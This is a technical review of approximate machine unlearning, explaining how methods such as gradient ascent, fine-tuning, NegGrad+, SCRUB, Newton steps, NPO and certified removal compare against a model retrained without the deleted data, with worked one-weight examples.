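# Approximate machine unlearning judged against a retrained model: methods, measures and failures

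## What unlearning aims at and why retraining is the yardstick

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) traces the term to Cao and Yang, who in 2015 wanted systems that could forget particular data, and everything derived from it, completely and quickly. The obvious method is to discard the model and train a new one without the data, which works but takes about as much computation as the first training run. Approximate unlearning instead edits the existing model to bring it close to the one retraining would have produced.

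Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and the survey *Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) lists similar rules in California and a proposed one in Canada. The first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, used a typical case in 2023, in which a model is trained to predict people's ages from photographs of their faces and some of those people then ask for their data to be deleted. Unlearning also has uses unrelated to privacy, such as removing training data that is out of date, wrongly labelled, harmfully biased or planted by an attacker.

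Deleting the stored photograph leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged, so the model may still reveal information about it. Xu and colleagues point to two kinds of attack that exploit this: membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data, and model inversion, which means reconstructing features of the training data from the model. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) note in *Forget What Comes Next* that language models can also reproduce fragments of their training text word for word, including personal details and copyrighted passages. Engineers can't simply find and remove one example's effect on the weights, because no known method traces that effect both accurately and with little computation.

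Retraining may well be the right choice for one small model and one request. But requests keep arriving, and each one would require another full training run. The competition's organisers accounted for this by requiring entries to finish in roughly a fifth of the time that retraining took. In federated learning, where a model learns from data that stay on many separate devices, the operator may not even have the data to retrain on.

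### The models and the data

Let $D$ be the full training data and $A$ the training procedure. Running $A$ on $D$ gives the **original model**, $A(D)$. The **forget set** $S$ is the part of $D$ whose influence must be removed, and the rest, $D \setminus S$, is the **retain set**. Training from scratch on the retain set alone gives the **retrained model**, $A(D \setminus S)$. An unlearning method $U$ uses $S$ and $D$ to modify the original model, producing the **unlearned model**, $U(A(D), S, D)$.

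Exact unlearning is any procedure whose results have the same distribution as retraining without the forget set. Plain retraining qualifies, as does a faster scheme that splits the training data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each, and retrains only the sub-models whose shards contained deleted examples. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) reports that an early version was an order of magnitude faster. The saving depends on where the deleted examples lie, and it disappears if they are spread over every shard. The competition report, *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), adds that such mixtures of sub-models may also perform worse than other designs. Approximate unlearning gives up the exact match in return for speed.

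The retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retain set, goes by several names. *On the Limitations and Prospects of Machine Unlearning for Generative AI* (2024) uses "gold standard model", and *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) also uses "gold standard" for its retrained baseline. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's thesis and Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi's *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) use "oracle", though the formulas in the latter also have the subscript "gold".

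A retrained model is an awkward yardstick because anyone who has one no longer needs the unlearned model. Researchers therefore make the comparison where retraining is practical, on small image classifiers or on language models that learn the data to be forgotten in a short final stage of training. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, needed about ten minutes to train a one-billion-parameter language model on a standard unlearning benchmark. A company that receives a deletion request for a large model has no retrained model to compare against.

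### What the model would have been

The retrained model represents the model that would have existed if the forget set had never been in the training data. It can still make correct predictions on the forget set because it generalises from similar examples in the retain set. For example, a classifier trained on photos of thousands of other cats will usually recognise a cat whose photos were deleted.

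A retrained model's accuracy on the forget set depends on which examples are in that set. In *Challenging Forgets* (2024), retrained image classifiers labelled about 94.4% of a randomly chosen forget set correctly, compared with 94.2% of ordinary test images. Similar accuracy is expected here because a retrained model has seen neither set. When the forget set was chosen to be as hard to unlearn as possible, the retrained models labelled every image in it correctly.

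A language model retrained without the forget set can still answer some questions about it. TOFU, a common benchmark, consists of questions and answers about invented authors, so a model cannot have learned the facts from other data. Shkabrii and colleagues took a forget set of 40 such questions and looked at those that the original model answered exactly as in its training data. The first two asked for an author's gender and birthplace, and the retrained model answered both correctly, presumably by inference from the name or the wording. The third asked what the author's parents did for a living, and the retrained model got it wrong. Of these three questions, only the third can show whether an unlearning method has removed anything. Over the whole forget set, the retrained model's answers still contained about 41% of the words in the reference answers, so an overlap of zero would be the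 wrong target.

The retain set sometimes nearly implies the deleted fact. Fazel and colleagues work with knowledge graphs, large collections of facts that link one entity to another, and with models that represent each entity as a list of numbers. Because facts in a graph predict one another, a model retrained without some of them can partly recover them from the rest. Fazel and colleagues count recovery as a failure to forget only when it exceeds the retrained model's.

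### Which examples retraining changes most

How much the retrained model differs from the original on a given example depends on how far the original had memorised it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave this a definition. For example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the memorisation score is

$$\text{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] \; - \; \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus i)}[f(x_i) = y_i].$$

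The first term is the probability that a model $f$ trained on all the data predicts the example's label, and the second is the same probability for a model trained without that example. Both probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. A score near 0 means that including the example made little difference to whether the model predicts its label, and a score near 1 means that the model gets the label right only because the example was in the training data.

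Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues illustrate a high score with a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A network trained on this photograph can learn to predict "chair" for it, but a network retrained without it is unlikely to do so. If 98 of 100 networks predict "chair" when trained with the example and 1 of 100 does when trained without it, the score is 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97. A correctly labelled photograph of a typical cat would score close to zero.

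Feldman argues that networks fit such examples because real data have a long tail of rare cases, many represented by a single example. A learner cannot distinguish a single example of a rare type from a meaningless outlier, and if it ignored both, it would lose accuracy on the rare types. On this account, a learner need not memorise a mislabelled example surrounded by similar, correctly labelled ones, but Feldman adds that training procedures for standard benchmarks memorise quite aggressively.

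Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculated that measuring the score directly would take millions of training runs for a data set of 50,000 examples, which is impractical. They instead trained a few thousand networks on random 70% subsets and, for each example, compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training examples scored 0.3 or more. These were a mixture of atypical images and outliers or labelling mistakes. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. A retrained model can therefore be somewhat less accurate than the original and still be the correct target.

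Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, applied the score to unlearning. From CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they drew three forget sets of 3,000 images each: those with the lowest scores, those nearest to 0.5 and those with the highest. The original models classified all three sets perfectly. Retrained models correctly classified 99.7% of the lowest-scoring images, 73.6% of the middle set and 23.4% of the highest-scoring images. On the least memorised images, the original model's accuracy is already nearly the same as a retrained model's, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that doing nothing may be an acceptable way to unlearn them.

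### A distribution of models

The phrase "the retrained model" is slightly misleading, because retraining can produce many different models. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. A number called the seed fixes both, so the same procedure on the same data gives different weights when the seed changes. The predictions change too. For the most memorised images, the 95% interval around Zhao and colleagues' 23.4% extends nearly six points either way. The target is therefore a distribution of models, and an unlearning method succeeds if the models it produces look like draws from that distribution. They need not match the weights of one particular retrained model, since a second retrained model would not match them either.

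The standard formal definition takes its shape from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one person's data can change the distribution of a procedure's results. An unlearning method $U$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible model weights,

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta,$$

$$\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta.$$

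For any collection of possible models, the probabilities that retraining and unlearning produce a model in it may differ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. If retraining produces such a model 10% of the time, then with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, unlearning must do so between about 9% and 11% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 3$, the factor is about 20 and the guarantee is very weak.

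If $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0$, the two distributions are identical, which is exact unlearning. If $\varepsilon = 0$ but $\delta = 0.05$, the two probabilities can still differ by up to five percentage points. Equivalently, when both parameters are zero, an observer who receives one model and has to guess whether it came from retraining or unlearning can do no better than chance, however much computing power the observer has.

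The stronger version of the definition requires the inequalities to hold for any data set and any forget set, while the weaker version, which the competition's organisers used, fixes both in advance. For most approximate methods on neural networks, nobody knows the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ in either version. Some methods have a proven bound under assumptions about the model and its training, and for the rest researchers rely on measurements.

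### Forgetting too little and too much

The simplest measure is accuracy on the forget set. The aim is to match the retrained model's accuracy, not to score as low as possible. Under-forgetting means scoring higher than the retrained model on this set, and over-forgetting means scoring lower.

Zhao and colleagues' experiment has examples of both. Fine-tuning here means further training on the retain set alone. The SalUn method trains the weights most relevant to the forget set towards wrong labels.

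| Accuracy on the forget set (CIFAR-10) | Least memorised | Middle | Most memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Retrained model | 99.7% | 73.6% | 23.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.2% | 82.9% | 45.8% |
| SalUn | 81.3% | 51.1% | 32.3% |

A retrained model gets about 9 of the 3,000 least memorised images wrong, and SalUn's unlearned model gets about 560 wrong. The original model did not need to train on these images to classify them correctly, so the 550 or so extra errors are damage rather than forgetting, and they fall on the images that somebody asked to have deleted. On the most memorised images, SalUn leaves accuracy above the retrained model's, although the uncertainty intervals overlap.

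The damage can also undo the privacy that the deletion was for. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* that a noticeably poor result on an example can reveal that someone unlearned it. If a model fails on a plain photograph of a cat but handles nearly all others like it, an attacker has good reason to suspect a deletion request. Zhao and colleagues also ran a simple membership inference attack on the least memorised images. After SalUn, the attack classified 96% of them as never trained on, which is a poor result because the figure for the retrained models was 1%.

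Kurmanji and colleagues think the right target for error on the forget set depends on the purpose of unlearning. For privacy, they want it to be only as high as retraining would make it. When the forget set consists of biased examples whose labels the model should never predict, they want it as high as possible. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues go further and use the word "untraining" only for matching a model retrained without the forget set, to distinguish this from removing a whole concept or behaviour.

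## How gradient updates and re-optimisation change a trained model

Most approximate unlearning methods train the original model a little further. They differ mainly in which data they train on and whether they raise or lower the model's error on those data. A few methods instead calculate a single correction to the weights.

Let $w$ be the model's weights. The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. $L_r(w)$ and $L_f(w)$ are the average losses on the retain set and the forget set. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so ordinary training takes small steps in the opposite direction.

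A model with one weight, $w$, is enough to compare the methods. Its training data are 2, 4, 6 and 20, it always outputs $w$, and its loss on a data point $x$ is the squared error $(w-x)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so the original model outputs 8. If 20 is removed, a retrained model outputs 4, the mean of 2, 4 and 6. A model this simple doesn't need approximate unlearning, but its retrained output is easy to calculate.

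### Gradient ascent, fine-tuning and NegGrad+

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \nabla L_f(w),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Training lowered the loss on these examples, so raising it again ought to undo the effect. In the example, the gradient for the 20 at $w = 8$ is $2(8-20) = -24$, and a step of 0.1 moves the output to 5.6. The next step moves it to 2.72, past the target of 4, and the one after that to −0.74. Each step multiplies the distance from 20 by 1.2, so the steps get longer and the output never settles. The numbers 2, 4 and 6 appear nowhere in the rule, so it has no reason to stop at their mean.

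Gradient ascent is attractive because it takes little compute and needs only the forget set. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 unlearning methods on image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, gradient ascent ran about 40 times faster than retraining but cut accuracy on the retain set from 98% to 34%.

Fine-tuning ignores the forget set and continues ordinary training on the retain set:

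$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L_r(w).$$

Fine-tuning and retraining both minimise $L_r$, and in the example they differ only in their starting point. The gradient is $2(w-4)$, and fine-tuning moves the output from 8 to 7.2 and then 6.56. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 4, so after 20 steps the output is 4.05.

Unlearning is harder in deep networks. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) tried to make a network forget 100 CIFAR-10 images of one class by fine-tuning it without them. They used a slightly larger step size than usual to encourage catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to get worse at things its current training leaves out. The fine-tuned network still classified all 100 images correctly, while networks retrained without them got about 19% wrong.

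A variation on the example explains this. Suppose the model has four weights, one for each data point, and training has moved them from zero to exactly 2, 4, 6 and 20. The loss on the retained points is already zero, so its gradient is also zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. The fourth weight stays at 20, whereas retraining would have left it at zero. A deep network falls between the one-weight and four-weight models, since its examples share weights but it has enough weights to fit nearly every example.

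Larger steps or longer training can move such a network away from its trained weights. With carefully chosen settings, Cadet and colleagues' fine-tuning lowered accuracy on a CIFAR-100 forget set from 98% to 55%, the same as the retrained model's. Other variants fine-tune only the last few layers, or first reset those layers to random values.

Kurmanji and colleagues proposed NegGrad+, which combines descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set. With a number $c$ to set the strength of the ascent, the update is

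$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L_r(w) + c\,\eta \nabla L_f(w).$$

The ascent term pushes the model away from the deleted data, and the descent term limits the damage. With $c = 0.1$ and the same step size, the one-weight model reaches 3.98 after six steps, almost matching the retrained model, but then settles at 2.22. With $c = 0.2$ it settles at 0, and with $c = 1$ or more it never settles. Retraining minimises the loss on the retain set alone, and adding any ascent term shifts the minimum, so NegGrad+ depends on early stopping even though it is much more stable than ascent alone.

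### Subtracting stored updates

*Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020) describes a more literal way to undo training. During training, the model's owner records which examples were in each batch (the small group of examples behind one update) and how much that batch changed the weights. When a deletion request arrives, the owner subtracts the changes from every batch that contained deleted data. *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) gives the rule as

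$$U(w) = w - \sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}[S \cap D_{e,b} \neq \emptyset]\,\Delta_{e,b}.$$

Here $D_{e,b}$ is batch $b$ in pass $e$ through the data, $\Delta_{e,b}$ is the change it made, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals one if the batch contains anything from the forget set $S$ and zero otherwise. Two successive requests give the same result as one combined request.

Subtracting an example's update can fail because later updates depended on it. Suppose the one-weight model is trained on 2, 4, 20 and 6, one at a time in that order. Its output moves all the way to the first number, half of the way to the second, a third of the way to the third and a quarter of the way to the fourth. The output is therefore a running mean, going 2, 3, 8.67, 8. The 20 contributed +5.67, and subtracting that leaves 2.33, whereas retraining without the 20 gives 4. The 6 pulled the output down from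 8.67, but without the 20 it would have pulled the output up from 3. Subtraction removes the 20's own update but leaves the 6's update unchanged. If the 20 had come last, no later update would have depended on it, and subtracting its contribution would have given exactly 4.

*Amnesiac Machine Learning* acknowledges this mismatch and argues that the effect is small if few batches contain deleted data. But if the forget set is a random 1% of the data and each batch has 128 examples, about 72% of batches contain at least one deleted example, and the method would undo most of the training. Kurmanji and colleagues also object to the storage it requires. The method cannot be used on a model whose owner kept no record.

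### The Newton step

The one-weight model gets to 4 in a single move if the step takes account of curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. For a model with many weights, the curvature of the loss on the retain set is a matrix of second derivatives, $B = \nabla^2 L_r(w)$, also called the Hessian. The Newton step is

$$w \leftarrow w - B^{-1}\nabla L_r(w).$$

In the example, the gradient of the average retained loss at 8 is 8 and the curvature is 2, so the step is 8/2 = 4 and the output is 4. The step reaches the minimum exactly because squared error is quadratic. Its curvature is the same everywhere, so the gradient is proportional to the distance from the minimum, and dividing the gradient by the curvature gives that distance. Golatkar and colleagues prove the same for any quadratic loss once training has converged. For training that stopped early, they give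 a longer formula that is exact for every random starting point if training moves in infinitely small steps.

The operator may not even need the retain set. If the losses are added up instead of averaged, the gradients of the retained and deleted data cancel at the original model's minimum. In the example they are +24 and −24. The Newton step can therefore use the gradient of the forget set, provided that somebody stored the curvature of the full loss at the end of training and can subtract the forget set's share. The summed curvature of 2, 4 and 6 is 6, so the output moves by −24/6 = −4. This is a gradient ascent step on the 20 with a step size of 1/6 instead of 0.1. Ascent was heading the right way all along, and what it lacked was the retained data's curvature to determine how far to go. (With many weights, the curvature changes the direction of the step too.)

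Influence functions, a standard statistical tool for estimating the effect of removing a data point, give nearly the same update. They usually use the curvature of all the data, including the point to be removed. In the example that curvature is 8, so the output moves by −24/8 = −3, to 5. The error shrinks as the forget set becomes a smaller part of the data.

In a deep network, the loss isn't quadratic, so the curvature at the original weights may be a poor guide to the curvature further away. The full curvature matrix is also very large. The networks in Cadet and colleagues' benchmark have about 11 million weights, which is small by current standards, yet the matrix for one of them would have about 120 trillion entries.

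A better approximation to the matrix would not solve the problem in the four-weight model. The retained loss is flat in the direction of the fourth weight, so the curvature there is zero and $B$ has no inverse. Every value of the fourth weight is equally good for 2, 4 and 6, so the retained data do not determine which value retraining would have produced. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Attribute-to-Delete*. When the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), the retrained model is unique and descent on the retain set finds it. In a deep network, however, the loss and the data alone do not determine the final model.

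### Covering the remaining error with noise

If a correction lands near the retrained model but not on it, random noise can hide the difference. Golatkar and colleagues call this scrubbing. They choose a scrubbing procedure $S(w)$ that keeps the following quantity low:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_r(S(w))] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S(w)\mid D)\,\|\,P(S_0(w)\mid D_r)\big).$$

The first term is the expected loss on the retain set $D_r$. The second uses the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. It compares scrubbed models with models trained only on $D_r$, and a procedure $S_0$ may also add noise to these retrained models. $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for forgetting. With unlimited noise, the divergence goes to zero, but the model becomes useless.

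Suppose the influence function sets the one-weight model to 5, while retraining gives 4. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both models gives two overlapping bell curves with a KL divergence of 0.5. A standard deviation of 3 reduces the divergence to about 0.06, so an observer who sees one output can hardly tell which model it came from. But noise raises the expected loss by its variance, which is 1 in the first case and 9 in the second. Without noise, the retrained model's average loss on 2, 4 and 6 is only 2.67.

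For a model with many weights, Golatkar and colleagues derive the noisy Newton step

$$w \leftarrow w - B^{-1}\nabla L_r(w) + (\lambda\sigma_h^2)^{1/4}\,B^{-1/4}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma_h$ reflects how inaccurate the Newton step is likely to be. The factor $B^{-1/4}$ puts the most noise where the retained loss curves least, so that it does the least harm. Whether updates like this come with formal guarantees depends on assumptions about the loss.

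The version for deep networks gives up a good deal of this. Golatkar and colleagues replaced the curvature with an approximation, the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to changes in the weights. They kept only its diagonal, which treats each weight separately. This turned out to be too crude for a Newton step but good enough for choosing the noise, so they dropped the step altogether. What remained, known as Fisher forgetting, adds noise around the original weights:

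$$w \leftarrow w + (\lambda\sigma_h^2)^{1/4}\,F^{-1/4}\,\epsilon.$$

This method relies on the original and retrained weights being close. In the one-weight example they are 4 apart, so the noise needs a standard deviation of 4 to give the same overlap that a standard deviation of 1 gave around 5. Golatkar and colleagues kept the distance small by pretraining their networks on other images and using the data in question only in a later stage. Even so, removing 100 CIFAR-10 images raised test error from 14.4% to 19.8%. A second version searches directly for the most noise that can be added without raising the loss on the retained data too much. Kurmanji and colleagues later found that Fisher forgetting took longer than the retraining it was meant to avoid.

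### SCRUB's alternating objectives

Kurmanji and colleagues' own method, SCRUB, keeps a frozen copy of the original model for reference. For each example $x$, let $d(x; w)$ be the KL divergence between the output probabilities of the original model and those of the model in training. SCRUB minimises

$$\frac{\alpha}{N_r}\sum_{x \in D_r} d(x;w) + \gamma L_r(w) - \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x \in S} d(x;w),$$

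where $N_r$ and $N_f$ are the sizes of the retain and forget sets. The first term keeps the outputs on retained examples close to the original model's, the second keeps those outputs correct, and the third drives the outputs on deleted examples away from the original's. Kurmanji and colleagues first tried the third term alone and found that it damaged performance on the retain set too.

The one-weight model shows why this happens in an extreme case. If each output stands for the centre of a bell curve of suitable width, $d$ becomes the squared distance from the original output, $(w-8)^2$. Because the model gives the same output for every data point, the first and third terms pull in opposite directions. With $\alpha = \gamma = 1$ they cancel, and the remaining term has its minimum at 4. If $\gamma$ stays at 1, the minimum moves to 6 with $\alpha = 2$ and to 0 with $\alpha = 0.5$. The conflict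 is only partial in a network that can give different outputs for different images, but some remains because those outputs depend on shared weights.

When Kurmanji and colleagues optimised all the terms together, the loss oscillated. SCRUB therefore alternates between one pass over the forget set, which raises $d$ there, and one pass over the retain set, which lowers the other two terms. It finishes with several extra passes over the retain set to restore any performance lost there. Training stops once error on the forget set has risen without harming performance on the retain set.

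This tends to produce a very high error on the forget set. That would be over-forgetting when the deletion is for privacy, so Kurmanji and colleagues added a procedure called rewinding for those cases. They save a copy of the model after every pass and set aside validation examples of the same kind as the forget set, for example from the same class. They then measure the final model's error on the validation examples and go back to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that value.

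Rewinding is a sensible way to estimate the retrained model's error without retraining, as long as the deleted examples are typical of their kind. Retrained classifiers made no mistakes on the hardest forget set in *Challenging Forgets*, so the validation error would have been too high a target there.

### Shrinking weights that the retained data do not support

Fine-tuning left the 20 in the four-weight model because nothing pushed on the fourth weight. One remedy is to push on every weight and let the retained data push back. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, describe a method by Jia and colleagues that fine-tunes on the retain set with a sparsity penalty:

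$$\min_w \; L_r(w) + \lambda \|w\|_1.$$

The penalty $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. It pulls each weight towards zero at a constant rate unless the loss on the retained data counteracts it. In the four-weight model, the first three weights settle slightly below 2, 4 and 6, and the fourth shrinks to zero, the value retraining would have given it. The penalty also introduces a small bias. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the one-weight model settles at 3.75.

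A real network starts from random weights instead of zeros. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, accordingly pull the weights back towards random starting values. At each step they draw a fresh set of such values, $w_{\text{init}}$, and compute

$$w \leftarrow \rho w + (1-\rho) w_{\text{init}} - \eta\nabla L_r(w) + c\,\eta\nabla L_f(w).$$

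With $\rho = 1$ this is NegGrad+. With $\rho = 0.9$ and no ascent term, the fourth weight would shrink from 20 to about 18 and then to about 16.2, with a little noise added at each step. The retained weights shrink too, and the descent term repeatedly restores them. Tran and Woo's analysis finds the same trade-off, with stronger shrinkage and stronger ascent doing more to remove the forget set but also raising the bound on error for the retain set.

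### Negative preference optimisation for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of that probability. This loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can go on raising it until the model no longer produces usable text. Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) in 2024 to slow this collapse. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ in the forget set, let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives the answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

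$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right).$$

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) performs gradient ascent with each example's gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original model. At the start $r = 1$, so the multiplier is 1 and the update is the same as plain gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, the multiplier falls towards zero, and $\beta$ controls how soon this happens.

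We can apply NPO to the one-weight model by treating the squared error as the negative log-probability under a normal distribution. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the usual step size, the output goes from 8 to 5.6 and then to 5.59, where it practically stops. With $\beta = 0.01$, the second step takes it to 3.60 and it keeps falling. NPO's updates slow down, which is a real improvement on gradient ascent, but where they slow down depends on $\beta$ and the original model, not on the retained data.

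SimNPO, which Chongyu Fan and colleagues introduced later in 2024, drops the comparison with the original model. With $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ for the current probability of the answer and $|y|$ for its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), it minimises the average of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \exp\left(\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_w(y \mid x) + \gamma\right)\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is an optional margin. The strength of the push now depends on how likely the answer is per token. NPO starts by pushing equally hard on every answer, whereas SimNPO pushes less on answers that the original model already thought unlikely. That seems closer to what retraining does, since examples the model hardly memorised should hardly change. Researchers usually add a loss on the retain set to either method, as in NegGrad+.

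### What the methods need and which remain in use

The methods require different data, so an operator's choice often depends on what data is available. The last column gives the one-weight model's output, where the target is 4.

| Method | Data and records needed | Final output in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Forget set | Never settles |
| Fine-tuning | Retain set | 4 |
| NegGrad+ ($c = 0.1$) | Both sets | 2.22 |
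| Amnesiac subtraction | Stored updates and batch lists | 2.33 (order 2, 4, 20, 6) |
| Influence function | Forget set, curvature of the full loss | 5 |
| Newton step | Retain set, or forget set and stored curvature | 4 |
| SCRUB ($\gamma = 1$) | Both sets, copy of the original model | 0, 4 or 6 ($\alpha$ = 0.5, 1 or 2) |
| Sparsity penalty ($\lambda = 0.5$) | Retain set | 3.75 |
| NPO without a retain term | Forget set, original model's probabilities | Stalls near 5.6 ($\beta = 0.1$) or passes 4 ($\beta = 0.01$) |

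Several of these methods are still standard comparisons for image classifiers. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) examines SCRUB, NegGrad+, the sparsity penalty and SalUn, which trains selected weights towards wrong labels. Tran and Woo compare their 2026 method with fine-tuning, SCRUB, SalUn and random labelling, which fine-tunes on the forget set with random labels. Plain gradient ascent is harder to justify as a comparison, because Cadet and colleagues found that it consistently performed badly and recommended NegGrad+ instead.

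### The missing-targets problem

When the one-weight model is retrained without the deleted 20, it outputs 4, so its squared error on that value is 256. The original model's error is 144, and gradient ascent raises it to 207 after one step and 299 after two. An operator who knew to aim for 256 could stop in between, but calculating that target requires the retrained model, which the operator doesn't have. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing-targets problem. It affects every method that deliberately raises the loss on the forget set.

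When more than one example is deleted, there may be no single point at which ascent should stop. Suppose the requests cover both the 4 and the 20. The retrained model then learns only from 2 and 6, whose mean is again 4. To match the retrained model, the error on the 20 should rise from 144 to 256, but the error on the 4 should fall from 16 to zero. Ascent on the 4 pushes the output up from 8, away from the target. Georgiev and colleagues point out that ascent assumes unlearning raises the loss on deleted examples and leaves it unchanged on retained ones, and that both parts of this assumption can fail. Near-duplicates in the retain set may keep the loss on a deleted example low, and the loss on a retained example may rise if similar examples that helped the model fit it are deleted.

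Georgiev and colleagues tracked how the outputs for individual images changed during unlearning with SCRUB on CIFAR-10. For each of a random selection of images, they recorded the range of retrained models' outputs, then checked how well the unlearned models' average output fitted that range as unlearning went on. Different images reached a good fit at different times, and many in the forget set then moved away from it. Whenever SCRUB stops, some images have changed too little and others too much. Rewinding can't fix this, because it uses one average error to choose a single checkpoint for the whole forget set.

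Hayes and colleagues tried stopping gradient ascent separately for each example, using a language model that had memorised 100 random strings. They trained other models without the strings to find out how probable each string should be after unlearning, an advantage that would be unrealistic in practice. During ascent they left a string out of the update whenever its probability had dropped below that level, and they stopped once more than half the strings were excluded. The probabilities of many excluded strings kept falling anyway. Hayes and colleagues think the model was probably learning to give any random string a high loss, so ascent on the remaining strings also lowered the probabilities of the excluded ones. A membership inference attack still had an accuracy of over 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Knowing the target probabilities is therefore not enough if the update rule can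 only lower a string's probability and cannot raise it again when it falls too far.

The problem also affects how much readers can infer from published comparisons. Cadet and colleagues tried 300 combinations of settings for each method and chose among them partly by how closely accuracy matched that of a retrained model. This is a fair test of a method's best performance, and it probably explains some of fine-tuning's good results, but an operator with a real deletion request would have to choose the step size and number of passes without that comparison. Georgiev and colleagues' solution, datamodel matching, predicts the retrained model's output on each example and trains towards that prediction, so that an output that has moved too far is pulled back.

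## What can be proved about closeness to a retrained model

Without a retrained model, an operator cannot measure how far an unlearned model is from one. But for some simple models, a proof can bound that distance in advance, and random noise can hide the remaining difference. Researchers call this certified unlearning. The certificate is the pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ from the formal definition, which bounds how well anyone could tell the unlearned model from a retrained one.

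Weights very close to those of a retrained model can still reveal that a deleted example was in the training data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a linear model in which each training example affects only its own weight. If the model were retrained without one of the examples, that example's weight would be exactly zero. If unlearning shrinks the weight to 0.001 instead, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees the nonzero weight can tell that the example was used in training.

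### Certified removal for linear models

Guo and colleagues work with linear models such as logistic regression, whose training loss includes a penalty on large weights. The penalty makes the loss strongly convex, so there is exactly one best set of weights. They delete an example with the Newton step in its forget-set form,

$$w^- = w^* + B^{-1} g,$$

where $w^*$ is the trained model, $g$ is the gradient of the deleted example's loss (with its share of the penalty), and $B$ is the curvature of the retained loss, added up over the examples. This step is exact for squared error, so no noise is necessary there, but it misses slightly for logistic regression. The gradient of the retained loss would be zero at the retrained optimum, so its length at $w^-$ measures the miss. Guo and colleagues prove that this leftover gradient is no longer than

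$$\frac{4\gamma C^2}{\lambda^2 (n-1)}.$$

Here $C$ limits the length of any one example's gradient, $\gamma$ limits how fast the curvature can change, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $n$ is the number of training examples. For logistic regression on inputs of length at most one, $C = 1$ and $\gamma = 1/4$. The bound is then 1 with $\lambda = 0.01$ and 10,001 examples, and about 0.1 with ten times as many examples.

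To hide this remainder, Guo and colleagues add noise during the original training, as a term $b^\top w$ in the loss, where $b$ is a random vector. In the one-weight model, retraining on 2, 4 and 6 with this term gives $4 - b/6$. Suppose $b$ was 0 and an imperfect removal step left the output at 5. Retraining with $b = -6$ would also have given 5. If −6 was nearly as likely a draw as 0, someone who sees the 5 can't tell whether it came from imperfect removal or from retraining. In general, a leftover gradient has the same effect as a shift in $b$ of the same length, so the noise must be broad enough that such a shift hardly changes the probability of $b$.

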